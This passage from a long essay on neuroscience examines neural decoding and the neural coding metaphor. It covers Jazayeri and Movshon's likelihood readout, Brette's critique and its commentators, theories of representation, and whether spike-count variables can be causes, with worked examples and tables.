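This readout doesn't need several of the ideal observer's advantages. It uses all the neurons, so it doesn't have to pick one out, and it processes spikes as they arrive. Accumulating evidence over time requires another circuit, which Jazayeri and Movshon suggest could come before or after the weighting is complete. They also don't let the readout use information that the brain would lack. Real neurons' responses are correlated, so the assumption of independence is usually wrong, but the correlations change from stimulus to stimulus. They write that a readout that corrected for these correlations would have to "sneak a peek" at the stimulus.

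The same weights can also serve different tasks. For neurons in area MT, a part of the visual cortex where most cells respond to the direction of motion, the formula becomes

log L(θ) = k Σ nᵢ cos(θ − θᵢ)

where θᵢ is the direction that neuron i prefers and k depends on how narrow the tuning is. To choose between two directions, the brain would compare the two corresponding output neurons. Subtracting one sum from the other gives each sensory neuron an effective weight proportional to sin(θᵢ − θₘ), where θₘ is the direction midway between the alternatives. When the alternatives are opposite, neurons tuned to either of them get the largest effective weight. When the alternatives are only 12° apart, the same neurons get about a tenth of the maximum (sin 6° ≈ 0.10), and neurons tuned well to either side matter more. No synapse has changed between the two tasks. Jazayeri and Movshon cite recordings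 from monkeys that fit this pattern, in which the neurons that best predicted an animal's choice were those tuned to the alternatives in a coarse task and those tuned further away in a fine one.

The model makes "the brain decodes direction" a specific hypothesis about synapses, but doesn't show that it is true. Jazayeri and Movshon derive the weights from the experimenter's tuning curves and give no rule by which synapses could learn them. *Decoding the activity of neuronal populations in macaque primary visual cortex* (Graf, Kohn and colleagues, 2011) tested how reliably a similar linear likelihood readout could estimate orientation from simultaneously recorded neurons, but a computer rather than the cortex added up the responses.

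### Which changes of context a fixed readout survives

Tuning curves depend on context, so a readout with fixed weights might fail as soon as conditions change. Two neurons are enough to see when this happens. Suppose neuron 1 and neuron 2 fire on average (10, 5) spikes in response to stimulus A and (5, 10) in response to stimulus B. The totals are both 15, as the readout requires. In natural logarithms, log 10 is about 2.30 and log 5 about 1.61. For a response of (10, 5), the two sums are

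A: 10 × 2.30 + 5 × 1.61 ≈ 31.1

B: 10 × 1.61 + 5 × 2.30 ≈ 27.6

The unrounded difference is 5 log 2, or about 3.5, so the response is 32 times as probable under A as under B. For any response (n₁, n₂), the difference is (n₁ − n₂) log 2, so the readout amounts to choosing A whenever neuron 1 fires more than neuron 2.

Now suppose the context changes, and the readout keeps its old weights.

| Context | Mean counts for A | Mean counts for B | Old readout's odds on A, given the mean response to A | Correct odds |
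|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (10, 5) | (5, 10) | 32 to 1 | 32 to 1 |
| Both neurons halved | (5, 2.5) | (2.5, 5) | 5.7 to 1 | 5.7 to 1 |
| Only neuron 1 halved | (5, 5) | (2.5, 10) | even | 12 to 1 |

Halving both neurons' responses makes the decision harder but leaves the rule correct. If the readout breaks ties at random, its accuracy falls from about 90% to about 82%, and no other readout of these two counts could do better. Jazayeri and Movshon prove in their supplementary material that if a change in the stimulus multiplies every neuron's response by the same factor, that factor drops out of the comparison. They say that changing the contrast of a grating, or the proportion of dots moving together in a motion display, scales tuning curves in roughly this way.

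Halving only neuron 1 is more damaging. The old readout is right about half the time when A is present and about 99% of the time when B is, because it has become biased towards B. But its weights are still correct. If context multiplies each neuron's response by its own factor cᵢ, the correct difference between the two log likelihoods is

Σ nᵢ log( fᵢ(A) / fᵢ(B) ) − Σ cᵢ ( fᵢ(A) − fᵢ(B) )

The factors cancel inside the logarithm and remain only in the second sum, which doesn't involve the spikes. In the example, the second sum contributes 2.5 in favour of A, which gives the odds in the table (e²·⁵ ≈ 12). The brain could correct the readout without changing the weights by giving the A output a constant extra input of 2.5 whenever this context holds. Accuracy would then be about 87% for each stimulus. In a large population, this correction might be unnecessary, because if the factors vary across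 neurons independently of the neurons' preferences, their effects on the second sum largely cancel.

A fixed readout therefore still works when all the neurons' responses scale together, and in a large population it also works when individual neurons change at random. It becomes biased when a change specifically affects the neurons that prefer one stimulus. If the context changes the shape of the tuning curves, as when place cells remap, the readout's weights are wrong. If neuron 1 came to prefer B and neuron 2 came to prefer A, the old readout would be wrong about 90% of the time.

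Perception sometimes makes the errors expected of a fixed decoder, one that does not adjust when neurons' responses change. After people watch a waterfall for a minute, the rocks beside it seem to drift upwards. Neurons that prefer downward motion have become less responsive, so the balance of activity shifts towards those that prefer upward motion. Peggy Seriès, Alan Stocker and Eero Simoncelli simulated such effects in *Is the homunculus "aware" of sensory adaptation?* (2009). A fixed decoder made errors consistent with those of human observers, for both the direction of motion and contrast, which supports it as a theory of perception in these cases.

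In other cases animals do adapt to context, and there are known ways for neural circuits to change their readout to do so. Marino Pagan, Carlos Brody and colleagues studied this in rats in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* (2025). The rats heard trains of sound pulses that differed in side and pitch, and a cue indicated whether to report the more frequent side or the more frequent pitch. The researchers identified three ways a network could make the same pulse count towards a decision in one context but not the other, and found evidence that individual rats combined them differently. But these rats were trained extensively on two contexts and were cued as to which one applied. An animal in unfamiliar surroundings has to work out the context from the same kind of ambiguous activity that it needs the context to interpret.

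### Treating the cortex as the receiver

In *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (2016), published before Brette's article, Lee de-Wit and colleagues asked who receives neural information. Shannon's model includes a receiver, but in much brain imaging the only receiver is the experimenter. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Opening the black box within the black box*, de-Wit and colleagues wanted researchers to ask whether the differences they record are "differences that could be decoded by the rest of the brain".

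If the cortex is the receiver, the experimenter has to find out which signals reach it and what it could do with them. A pattern classifier, a program that learns to use brain recordings to tell stimuli apart, may succeed by exploiting differences between small blocks of tissue in an fMRI scan. But no neuron receives the average activity of such a block. Even with single cells, an experimenter can record from neurons whose axons never leave the area, while other areas receive output only from cells that project to them.

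In their commentary on Brette, *Is information theory, or the assumptions that surround it, holding back neuroscience?*, de-Wit and colleagues blame the assumptions. They argue that neuroscientists pay too little attention to the appropriate receiver and channel, concentrate on decoding parts of the brain, and often assume that perception is veridical, meaning that its task is to recover the physical properties of the stimulus. Visual illusions show why that last assumption matters. Two lines of equal length look unequal if one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has inverted arrowheads. A decoder trained to report true length would score well by calling them equal, but it would disagree with the person whose brain supplied the data. De-Wit and colleagues think information theory could help explain the brain if neuroscientists questioned these assumptions, whereas Brette wants to abandon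 the coding metaphor.

Alex Gomez-Marin's commentary, *A clash of Umwelts*, summed up the faulty inference as "we can, therefore they must". "Umwelt" is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as it exists for a particular animal. Gomez-Marin regards the inference as a form of anthropomorphism, since it credits an animal with the experimenter's view. The pattern decoder that Goodman and colleagues applied to the simulated cat located sounds more accurately than any real cat, which shows that "must" is too strong. Successful decoding is still some evidence of what an animal uses, and it is better evidence when the readout is simple, because natural selection and learning both have a chance to exploit information that is useful and simple to extract. Even then, it only justifies looking for such a readout in the animal.

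### Bayesian decoding

Some neuroscientists go further and propose that the brain is a Bayesian decoder, which combines likelihoods with prior probabilities by Bayes' rule. Rahnev (2019), in *The Bayesian brain*, complained that nobody had clearly defined the claim. It might mean that people merely behave as if they used Bayes' rule, or that the brain literally contains a likelihood function and a prior and combines them. Rahnev argued that only the literal claim is about the brain, and that there was no direct evidence for it.

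The usual evidence that the brain computes with probabilities is that people often perform close to the Bayesian optimum. Rahnev replied that studies have found suboptimal performance at least as often, and that a process that doesn't use probabilities can perform optimally. In the two-neuron readout, for example, a cell that fired whenever neuron 1 was more active than neuron 2 would make the best possible choice between A and B, but we could not tell from the cell whether it was computing likelihoods or just comparing two inputs.

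Rahnev also spelled out what a literal Bayesian decoder would need. It would have to average over everything else that affects the response:

p(r | s) = Σ p(r | s, c) p(c | s)

Here c is a combination of values for contrast, background, attention, arousal and so on. With twelve such variables and ten values of each, the sum has 10¹² terms. The decoder would also have to isolate "the response" from a continuous stream of spikes, and would need the set of possible stimuli in advance.

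Jazayeri and Movshon's result weakens the objection about averaging, because a variable that only scales the whole population's activity drops out without averaging. Their model doesn't explain how a decoder would know the possible stimuli, because it starts with one output neuron for each. Movshon was more optimistic about the evidence than Rahnev. He wrote in 2013 that experiments had uncovered circuits that represent, "and perhaps directly compute", the statistically optimal quantities. Much of the disagreement is about whether the circuits compute those quantities, because a match between activity and a likelihood is only a correspondence until someone shows what the activity does.

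### Is "the brain decodes" a metaphor too?

Even if researchers found Jazayeri and Movshon's output neurons, with the right weights, Brette would still object that "the brain decodes the stimulus" is a metaphor. A telegraph operator decodes a signal into words, which someone then reads, but the output neurons produce more spikes. If those spikes also need a decoder, the explanation never ends. If they don't, it is unclear why the first spikes needed one. George Reeke made a related complaint in his commentary, that theorists rely on a homunculus, a little observer in the head, to do the hard part of the job but leave it out of their model.

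Decoding leads to a regress only if it has to end with a reader. Suppose the output neuron for A excites the muscles that turn the head left, and the output neuron for B excites those that turn it right. When the spikes reach the muscles, the head turns, and nothing has to read them. An experimenter can describe the whole sequence literally and test that description by adding spikes to neuron 1 and seeing whether the head turns left more often. Calling the middle of this sequence "decoding" means that a circuit's output depends on its input in a way that usually produces the correct movement. Decoding in this sense involves less than a telegrapher's decoding, but the claim that a circuit does it could still be false.

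Brette's objection is stronger against what the word "decode" suggests about the steps between stimulus and action. Decoding a stimulus sounds like working out its value and then acting on it, so researchers may look for a place where the brain holds the decoded value, and there may be no such place. Jazayeri and Movshon themselves doubted that the cortex has an area that represents sensory likelihood separately from plans for movement, since area MT connects directly to areas that plan movements. They suggested that the brain might calculate likelihoods separately for behaviours that use different motor systems. The eyes and the hand could then each respond correctly to a moving target through different weighted sums of the same spikes, without a shared estimate of its direction anywhere in the brain.

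## When does a signal represent something for the organism?

An output neuron's spikes can make an animal turn its head without anyone reading them. That explains how the spikes have an effect, but it doesn't tell us whether they mean anything to the animal, such as that there is a sound on the left. Brette's second argument against the coding metaphor is about meaning, which Shannon deliberately left out of his theory.

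### Information by reference

Brette argues that codes carry information only by reference, so they inform only someone who already knows what the signals refer to. Suppose a warning light in a car comes on when the oil pressure is low. A driver who has read the manual learns that the pressure is low, while a driver who hasn't learns only that a light is on, even though the mutual information between the light and the oil pressure is the same for both.

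Calculations of mutual information assume this knowledge. The cell that fired only to vertical bars supplied 1 bit because the experimenter knew that one of two bars would appear, but not which one. Nothing in the spikes indicates that the alternatives were two bars rather than two smells.

The psychologist Mark Bickhard has long argued that codes cannot explain where meaning comes from. Three dots can stand for the letter S in Morse code, but only for people who already know the letter S. In a commentary supporting Brette, Bickhard and Mirski argue that an encoding needs an interpreter who already represents the signal, the thing it stands for and the relation between them. Explaining the interpreter's knowledge by a second code leads to an endless regress, much like explaining a decoder by another decoder. Bickhard calls the view that leads to this regress "encodingism".

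The regress shows that a code can't be the original source of an animal's knowledge of the world, just as no one could learn what an oil leak is from a Morse table. The brain could still contain codes.

Brette finds a related paradox in Barlow's hypothesis that sensory pathways remove redundancy. For example, the points in a row might be black or white equally often, with each point matching the one before it nine times out of ten. Encoding each point separately takes 1 bit per point. An ideally efficient code uses the matches to reduce this to about 0.47 bits for each point after the first, but its output looks like a series of coin tosses.

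Someone who received the uncompressed signal for long enough could notice that neighbouring points in the row tend to match, which is a first step towards discovering that the world contains extended surfaces. They could never notice this from the ideally compressed signal alone, because the code has removed every regularity. To reconstruct the row, they would need the compression rule, which is already based on the fact that neighbours tend to match. A more efficient code therefore requires its reader to know more beforehand.

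This is a problem for anyone who thinks the brain learns about the world by reading an efficient code. It is less of a problem for Barlow's account of the retina, because evolution or experience could have built the regularities into the retina's connections, and because sensory pathways remove only part of the redundancy. Barlow wrote in 2001 that his early emphasis on compression had been mistaken and that redundancy is important for learning what the world is like.

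In his response, Brette makes a similar point about adaptation, the decline in many sensory neurons' firing when a stimulus stays constant. Adaptation is often said to increase the information that neurons transmit. He objects that the extra information is available only to a reader who knows how the code has changed, and that the receiving neurons can't get this knowledge because they have no separate access to the stimulus.

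### The iguana

If animals don't get their knowledge from codes, they need another source, and Brette suggests one through the example of an iguana. If the iguana can't move its head, all it gets from a sound on its right is the delay between the sound's arrival at one ear and at the other. Nothing about that delay indicates that it has anything to do with a place.

Now suppose the iguana can turn its head. The delay changes as it turns, and it changes in a regular way. With illustrative numbers, let each degree between the nose and the source add 2 microseconds to the delay:

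delay = 2 × (φ − h)

Here φ is the direction of the source and h the direction of the head, both measured in degrees to the right of the body's midline. If the head starts straight ahead and the delay is 60 microseconds, turning 10° to the right reduces the delay to 40 microseconds, and turning 30° reduces it to zero. The same rule holds for a rustle, a hiss or a snapping twig. An iguana that has learned the rule can predict from a delay of 60 microseconds that turning 30° to the right will bring the delay to zero. "30° to the right" then has a meaning for the iguana that doesn't depend on an experimenter measuring the angle, because it concerns what will happen if the iguana moves.

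Brette compares this with the way scientists build knowledge by looking for laws that relate their observations. Two commentators, Schultz and Gava, objected that information can't be built. Brette thinks they meant Shannon information, which processing can only preserve or reduce, and replies that he was proposing a different, more biological concept of information. But the iguana example is also consistent with Shannon's rule, because when the iguana moves, it receives new delays and has signals about its own movement, and together these can carry more information about the source than the first delay did.

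Brette adds that neural codes cannot represent relations like the iguana's rule. If a code is just the set of active neurons, it has no structure. The neurons for "cat", "dog" and "chases" would all be active whether the cat chased the dog or the dog chased the cat. Extra neurons for each combination, such as "cat as chaser", would remove this ambiguity, but the brain would need a great many of them. The iguana's rule could instead lie in the strengths of the synapses between neurons sensitive to the delay and neurons that control the neck. The rule would then be part of the brain but not a code, since the activity at any moment would reflect only one delay and one movement.

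But movement during the sound can't explain everything. In his response, Brette mentions an experiment in which cats heard a click lasting 100 microseconds and then looked towards its source. The click ended before the cats moved, so they couldn't have tracked the sound. They must already have had some grasp of how delays relate to places, and something in their brains must have outlasted the click. The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio call problems like this "representation-hungry". Brette accepts that representation matters in such cases, but he denies that a neural code explains it.

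### Birch and Smortchkova's conditions

Most philosophers who use the concept of representation agree with Brette that correlation is not enough. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), which reviews the philosophy for researchers in machine learning, gives a reason that goes back to Jerry Fodor. Suppose a pattern of brain activity represents dogs simply because dogs cause it. On a dark night, a fox may cause it too. We want to say the animal has mistaken a fox for a dog, but if the pattern represents whatever causes it, then it represents "dog or fox", and the animal has made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

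A weaker correlation doesn't explain how a signal can be wrong. If dogs cause a neural pattern nine times in ten and foxes cause it the tenth time, an experimenter can calculate how much information the pattern carries about dogs, but the calculation doesn't make the response to the fox an error. Many philosophers therefore consider what the pattern does as well as what causes it. In teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain meaning by function, what a signal represents depends partly on the functions of the systems that receive it.

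Birch and Smortchkova's commentary draws on this tradition to argue that Brette has shown the need for a theory of representation rather than a reason to give up neural codes. They hold that neural activity that correlates with a property represents it only if later processes exploit the correlation. The activity must guide action, and the correlation must help explain why the action succeeds. The activity must also be capable of misrepresenting.

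They apply these conditions to mirror neurons, cells in a monkey's premotor cortex that fire both when the monkey performs an action, such as grasping food, and when it sees someone else perform it. Recording such a cell shows that its firing correlates with the sight of a grasp. If other neurons responded to this firing by preparing the monkey to reach for the food first, they would be exploiting the correlation. If the monkey often got the food because the firing correlates with real grasps, the correlation would also explain its success.

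If an experimenter secretly removes the food from behind a screen and the cell still fires when a hand disappears behind it, the monkey prepares to compete for food that no one is grasping. The cell has misrepresented the situation, because its firing led to an action that usually succeeds only when there is a grasp. A disjunctive content such as "a grasp, or a hand going behind a screen with nothing there" would not explain the successes, so the conditions also give a reason to prefer the simpler content, "a grasp."

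Nobody in this story has to interpret the firing, so Bickhard's regress does not begin. But the story about the other neurons is hypothetical, and researchers still disagree about what mirror neurons contribute to behaviour. Someone who accepts these conditions should therefore regard "mirror neurons represent the actions of others" as a claim that recordings suggest but can't establish on their own. This is much the same verdict as Brette's, reached by a theory that allows neurons to represent. (Jacqueline Harding has proposed comparable criteria for language models.)

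### Learning a code without a codebook

The conditions don't explain how neurons could come to use a correlation that none of them has information about. In their commentary *Modest and immodest neural codes*, Rosa Cao and Charles Rathkopf argue that Brette's objections work against "immodest" codes, which scientists define in their own terms and ascribe to neurons, but not against "modest" codes, which neurons could learn for themselves as policies for action.

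A signalling game of the kind the philosopher Brian Skyrms studied shows how this is possible. The world is in state 1 or state 2, equally often. A sender sees the state and sends signal A or B. A receiver sees only the signal and performs act 1 or act 2. Both get a reward if the act's number matches the state's. At first they choose at random and succeed half the time.

The players learn by drawing balls from urns. The sender has an urn for each state and the receiver has an urn for each signal, and each urn starts with one ball for each option. Each player draws a ball from the urn for the current state or signal, makes the choice it indicates, and puts it back. After a success, each player adds another ball of the same kind to that urn. In any urn, one success raises the probability of the same choice next time from 1/2 to 2/3, and ten successes in a row raise it to 11/12. Mathematicians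 have proved that in this simplest game the players are certain in the long run to settle on a different signal for each state and the right act for each signal. The information the signal carries about the state therefore rises from zero to one bit.

Neither player starts with a codebook, and the receiver never sees the state. It learns only what to do when signal A arrives. One could describe A as meaning "the world is in state 1" or "perform act 1", and nothing in the receiver favours the first description. Similarly, a neuron deep in the brain might learn when firing leads to good results without any access to bars, faces or directions in space.

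The game answers Bickhard's regress more directly than Birch and Smortchkova's conditions do, because it shows how a signal can acquire a use through trial and reward alone. But it makes generous assumptions. If state 1 occurs nine times out of ten, the players may settle on performing act 1 whatever the signal, which earns a reward 90% of the time and leaves the signal meaningless. The game also supplies a fixed list of states, signals and acts, and a reward that reaches both players. An iguana has to find out what the relevant states are, and a neuron many synapses from any muscle may receive little feedback about its own contribution. Cao and Rathkopf expect only modest gains in explanation from modest codes.

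### Brette's rejoinder

Several commentators took Brette to be against representations altogether, while others regretted that he still believed in them. Brette attributes this to a confusion between mental representations and neural encodings. The arguments for mental representations are based on behaviour, since people and animals act on abstract properties, such as the location of a sound source, even when the source is silent or absent. They behave as if they had representations, but Brette thinks this doesn't support the further claim that the firing of particular neurons encodes what they represent.

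Brette's example of how that step can go wrong comes from hearing. People and many other mammals locate high-pitched sounds mainly by the difference in loudness between the two ears, so researchers looked for neurons that compute this difference. They found cells in the lateral superior olive, a brainstem structure, whose firing rate rises or falls steadily with the difference. For decades the accepted account was that these cells encode it. According to Brette, experimenters discovered in 2018 that they had mistakenly been recording from interneurons, which act locally, rather than from the principal cells, which send their axons to other areas. They had missed the principal cells because those fire only briefly in response to sounds from one side.

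This discovery did not undermine the behavioural evidence that animals use loudness differences, but the claim about which cells carry them had to change. Birch and Smortchkova can accept the example, because their first condition requires that later stages receive the activity, and the recordings had not established this.

Brette also objects, more radically, that a representation can't be a state of the brain at all. He illustrates this with the television series *Bewitched*, in which a witch twitches her nose and everyone else freezes. If a brain state were enough for an experience, frozen people would go on having the same experience until she released them, but it seems more natural to suppose that they experience nothing. He concludes that perceiving is an activity and that a representation must be a process. This is plausible for experience, but a defender of codes can easily reply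 that telegraphy uses a code even though a frozen telegraph office would transmit nothing. Similarly, a signal in a signalling game has its meaning only through what the receiver does with it.

Brette's alternative is close to what some of his critics want. He endorses the "pragmatic representations" described in Paul Cisek's commentary, which Cisek defines as "activity that doesn't describe the world but instead mediates interaction with it". He takes from Mirski and Bickhard the idea that representations are anticipations of possible interactions and their results. The iguana's grasp of "30° to the right" is one such anticipation. Brette also mentions a children's book in which a frog sees a potty as a bathtub and a mouse sees it as a slide, and these views are anticipations too.

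Anticipation also gives Mirski and Bickhard's side its own account of error. If the iguana turns 30° and the delay doesn't vanish, the iguana itself can detect that something has gone wrong. In the mirror neuron example, only an observer who knows what is behind the screen can call the cell's firing a mistake. Bickhard considers this difference crucial because an animal can't learn from an error that only an observer can identify. The monkey would discover its mistake when it reached behind the screen and found nothing, but Birch and Smortchkova's conditions don't require that discovery.

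Modest codes and pragmatic representations both depend on what activity leads an animal to do, but they differ in what an experimenter should look for. Even a modest code requires a dependable relation between a signal and a state, which one could write down as a table. Brette does not generally expect to find such a table. His example is the stretch reflex, in which a sensory neuron responds to the stretching of a muscle and excites a motor neuron that makes the muscle contract. He argues that showing the whole loop is stable is enough to explain why the muscle returns to its usual length, without finding a code for stretch in the sensory neuron. This works well for a reflex, but the cat that turns its eyes to a click that has already ended is a harder case, and Brette concedes that his approach raises more questions than it answers.

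### Later criteria from neuroscientists

Neuroscientists have since tried to make the requirements explicit. Konrad Kording said in Penn Today's *defining neural representation* that the word "representation" "might mean something very different from one professor to another." In *Three aspects of representation in neuroscience* (2022), Baker, Lansdell and Kording distinguished correlation with the represented content, a causal role in behaviour, and teleology, meaning a goal or purpose that the behaviour serves. Teleology makes error possible, because a signal that has a purpose can fail to fulfil it.

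Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, which *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* published in 2026, went into more detail about the statistics. Its eight authors include Brette's critic David Barack. They name four dimensions of representation, three of which they define with information theory. Write s for the property of interest, n for other properties, r for the neural response and H for entropy, which is the uncertainty about a variable in bits. Then:

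sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s;r) / H(r)

invariance = 1 − I(n;r | s) / H(r | s)

Sensitivity, specificity and invariance each range from 0 to 1. Sensitivity is the fraction by which the response reduces uncertainty about the property. Specificity is the fraction of the response's variability that the property accounts for. Invariance is high if other properties make no further difference to the response once the property is known.

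The simplified cone, which receives light of two wavelengths at two intensities, shows what entropy and information add to a tuning curve. Its response is 0.5 a quarter of the time, 1 half of the time and 2 a quarter of the time. The entropy of these responses is therefore 1.5 bits, of which 0.5 bit is information about wavelength.

| Measure, for wavelength | Intensity varies | Intensity fixed at 1 |
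|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.5 | 1 |
| Specificity | 0.33 | 1 |
| Invariance to intensity | 0 | not testable |

The right-hand column describes the experiment that would lead someone to report that the cone encodes wavelength. Its scores are perfect, but the most revealing measurement is missing. Pohl and colleagues make the general point with an example about apples. If the red apples in an experiment are ripe and the green ones are not, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness unless the experimenter varies the two separately.

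The fourth dimension is functionality, which requires that the brain use the information in the response. "Use implies causality", they write, citing Brette among others, so correlation cannot establish it. They describe a brain area that receives spillover from a real representation of an apple's ripeness. Activity there would predict both the ripeness and the person's decision to eat, but it would play no part in producing that decision. To test whether the brain uses the information, researchers have to intervene on the activity itself, for instance by electrical stimulation.

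Evidence that the brain uses some activity doesn't settle what that activity represents, however. For example, damage to the human parietal cortex impairs people's handling of numbers of objects, as does magnetic stimulation, which is good evidence that activity there has a function. But in one fMRI study, the number to which a patch of parietal cortex responded most depended on the size of the items, so the activity might represent a mixture of number and size. The dispute is about invariance, or whether the response to number stays the same when other properties, such as size, change. Pohl and colleagues mention that the findings might be reconciled if the cortex represents number as such only when the task requires it.

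*What does it mean to represent?* (2022) argues that even causal and teleological conditions are too weak, because a true representation must be able to be active independently of the thing it represents, as when someone remembers a face. It proposes that representations are memory patterns that experience can contradict.

The heart shows why someone might want a stricter condition. Its pacemaker cells spike faster when a person runs faster. The spikes make the heart pump blood, and because their rate matches the effort, they help the runner keep going. They therefore correlate with running speed, have a causal role and serve a purpose. Yet Schultz and Gava, who defended neural codes, agreed that it would be wrong to say that the heart's cells encode running speed. Brette complained that they had no clear reason for excluding the heart. Requiring that the activity can occur without its object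 may not exclude it either, because a runner's heart often speeds up on the starting line, before the running starts. Requiring that later experience can contradict the activity works better, because nothing in the heart compares the early beats with the race that follows.

| Condition | Can correlation establish it? | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|
| The activity varies with the property | Yes | Baker and colleagues; Pohl and colleagues |
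| Other properties make little difference | Yes | Pohl and colleagues |
| Later processes use the activity | No | Birch and Smortchkova; Baker and colleagues; Pohl and colleagues |
| The use serves a goal or explains success | No | Birch and Smortchkova; Baker and colleagues |
| The activity can misrepresent | No | Birch and Smortchkova |
| The activity can occur without its object, and experience can contradict it | No | *What does it mean to represent?* |

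Pohl and colleagues explain how to look for misrepresentation, although it isn't one of their four dimensions. If a bar is tilted by 30° and a person reports 25°, the error may have arisen in the activity that represents the bar or at a later stage. A correct model of how the brain reads that activity should give 25° on that trial if the error arose in the activity, and 30° if it arose later.

### What researchers mean by "representation"

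Pohl and colleagues believe that neuroscientists already implicitly agree on what characterizes representation. In a survey published in 2023, Luis Favela and Edouard Machery had tested how researchers apply the word. They gave 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers from several countries descriptions of brain activity in response to a stimulus, and asked how well various phrases fitted, such as that the activity "represents" the stimulus, "carries information" or is "about" the stimulus. Answers were similar across the three disciplines, but respondents were uncertain about which kinds of activity involve representation. They preferred purely causal descriptions, in which the stimulus produced the response.

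This counts against the claim of implicit agreement but doesn't refute it, because people can use a word competently in their own laboratory and still hesitate over a short description of an imaginary case. The preference for causal language is more telling, since many of these researchers write "represents" in their papers but chose a phrase that commits them to less when given the option.

According to the podcast Brain Inspired, Favela and Machery concluded that researchers use the term "representation" in a confused and unclear way, but have since suggested that slightly different uses may be all right because they could help disciplines communicate. In *What are we talking about?*, a group of researchers who disagree about the definition asked scientists to account for the different ways they use the term, which range from a simple correlation to a model of the world that works offline.

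In *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa defend some of the vagueness in how scientists use the term. Scientists often don't know what they are looking for until they find it, and an early definition can suggest a precision that nobody has yet achieved. This is a good reason to allow calling a newly recorded response a representation as a working hypothesis, but it doesn't justify letting the term's meaning shift later in the same paper.

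## Can a coding variable be a cause?

Most theories of representation require neural activity to vary with the world and to do something for the animal. Spikes act on other neurons. But a coding study attributes information to a coding variable, such as a spike count in a fixed window. The experimenter calculates this variable from the spikes, and it need not have the effects that they have.

Brette's weaker claim is that a variable can carry information about a stimulus and still have no effect on what the animal does. His stronger claim is that spike counts over a time window and averages over trials can't be causes at all, because the brain is a dynamical system, whose present state determines how it changes next, and is full of feedback loops.

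### Informative signals that do something else, or nothing

Brette's clearest example for the weak claim is the blood-oxygen signal from which Naselaris and colleagues reconstructed photographs. The signal peaks about five seconds after a picture appears. The person has already seen the picture by then, so the peak can't have caused them to see it.

In his commentary, Roberto Gulli objected to treating blood signals and spikes alike. He has good grounds, because a spike affects the next cell, and physiologists know of no comparable way for a pattern of blood oxygen to make someone see a particular photograph. Huetz and colleagues also defended the causal role of codes, pointing out that electrical stimulation of the auditory nerve makes people hear sounds. Brette replies that everyone accepts that neural activity has effects, but he doubts that the quantity in the coding study has them. He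 thinks people overlook the difference because they use "neural code" as another name for neural activity.

A coding analysis can pick the wrong variable even when the spikes are vital, as in the heart. An analyst who plotted the firing rate of a runner's heart cells against running speed would find a rate code, but the relative timing of the spikes keeps the runner alive. The upper chambers contract 0.1 to 0.2 seconds before the lower ones, and the cells of each chamber contract nearly together. In ventricular fibrillation, the cells of the lower chambers keep spiking several times a second but out of step, so the heart pumps almost no blood and the person loses consciousness within seconds.

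Schultz and Gava excluded the heart because, they argued, a reasonable coding analysis would identify the appropriate variables. But to choose relative timing, the analyst would already have to know that the spikes drive a pump, which a plot of rate against running speed doesn't show. Still, the example doesn't support the strong claim, because the rate has effects of its own as long as the timing within each beat is right. If disease has slowed someone's heart to 30 beats a minute, a pacemaker that raises the rate to 70 can relieve their dizziness and fatigue.

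Brette's next example is a famous neuron that Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues described in 2005. They recorded from people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. The neuron, in the hippocampus, fired in response to various photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all to photographs of other people, animals and buildings. To measure its response to a picture, the researchers counted the spikes between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared and took the median over six presentations. Someone who pressed a button 600 milliseconds after the picture appeared could not have used spikes from the last 400 milliseconds of that window. And no one could recognize the picture on its first showing by using a median that includes five later ones.

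Paramecium is a single-celled organism, so its spikes don't send signals to other neurons. When it bumps into something, its membrane produces a spike that makes its hair-like cilia beat in reverse, and the animal backs away and changes direction. It also turns more often when conditions in the water get worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in any one second it spikes with probability 0.3 if conditions are worsening and 0.1 if they are improving, and that the two are equally likely. The presence or absence of a spike in that second then carries just under 0.05 bits of information about the conditions. In a mutant with the two probabilities swapped, spikes would carry the same amount of information, but the animal would turn more often when conditions were improving. Brette uses Paramecium to argue that spikes have to suit the organism's goals, which is a different requirement from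 transmitting information efficiently.

These cases establish the weak claim. Gulli considers the fallacy trivial, since every scientist knows that correlation is not causation. Brette answers that his criticism goes deeper, because in many systems the relation between two components doesn't have the form "A causes B", so further testing won't show that it does.

### The argument against windows and averages

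Brette compares the brain to a tent. The poles hold up the canvas and the tension in the canvas keeps the poles upright, so neither comes first. His argument for the strong claim has roughly these premises:

1. What a brain does next depends on its state now and on whatever is acting on it now.
2. A coding variable summarises spikes over a window or over many trials, so it isn't part of the brain's state at any moment.
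3. A quantity that isn't part of the state at any moment can't affect what happens next.
4. During the window, the neuron's spikes affect other neurons and the animal's movements, which in turn affect the neuron's later spikes.

The first three premises together imply that a coding variable can't be a cause. The fourth means that even if the count could be a cause, it would partly be an effect of what the neuron had already done.

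The argument is sound for averages over trials, because the median response to Aniston's photograph never existed in the patient's brain. The median may still be good evidence about something that did exist there, such as the cell's tendency to fire when she appears, much as the average result of a drug trial is evidence about the drug but doesn't cause any patient's recovery.

Counts over a window are harder to dismiss. A receiving neuron has a voltage, which is certainly part of the brain's present state, and the voltage depends on recent spikes. In a simple model, each arriving spike raises the voltage by one unit, and the effect then fades exponentially:

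V(t) = Σ exp(−(t − tᵢ)/τ)

The sum runs over the spikes that have arrived by time t, tᵢ is the arrival time of spike i, and τ is the time in which a spike's effect falls to about 37% of its original size. V is a spike count that gives less weight to older spikes. The receiving cell's membrane, rather than the experimenter, sets the time window for this count, and the window moves forward with time. The premise that no summary of past spikes belongs to the present state is therefore false. The experimenter's window, from 300 to 1,000 milliseconds after a picture appears, is still unlikely to match any cell's.

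### When a spike count makes a difference

The philosopher James Woodward's account of causation in *Making Things Happen* (2003) helps to decide such cases. Roughly, X is a cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, in at least some circumstances. The intervention must not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.

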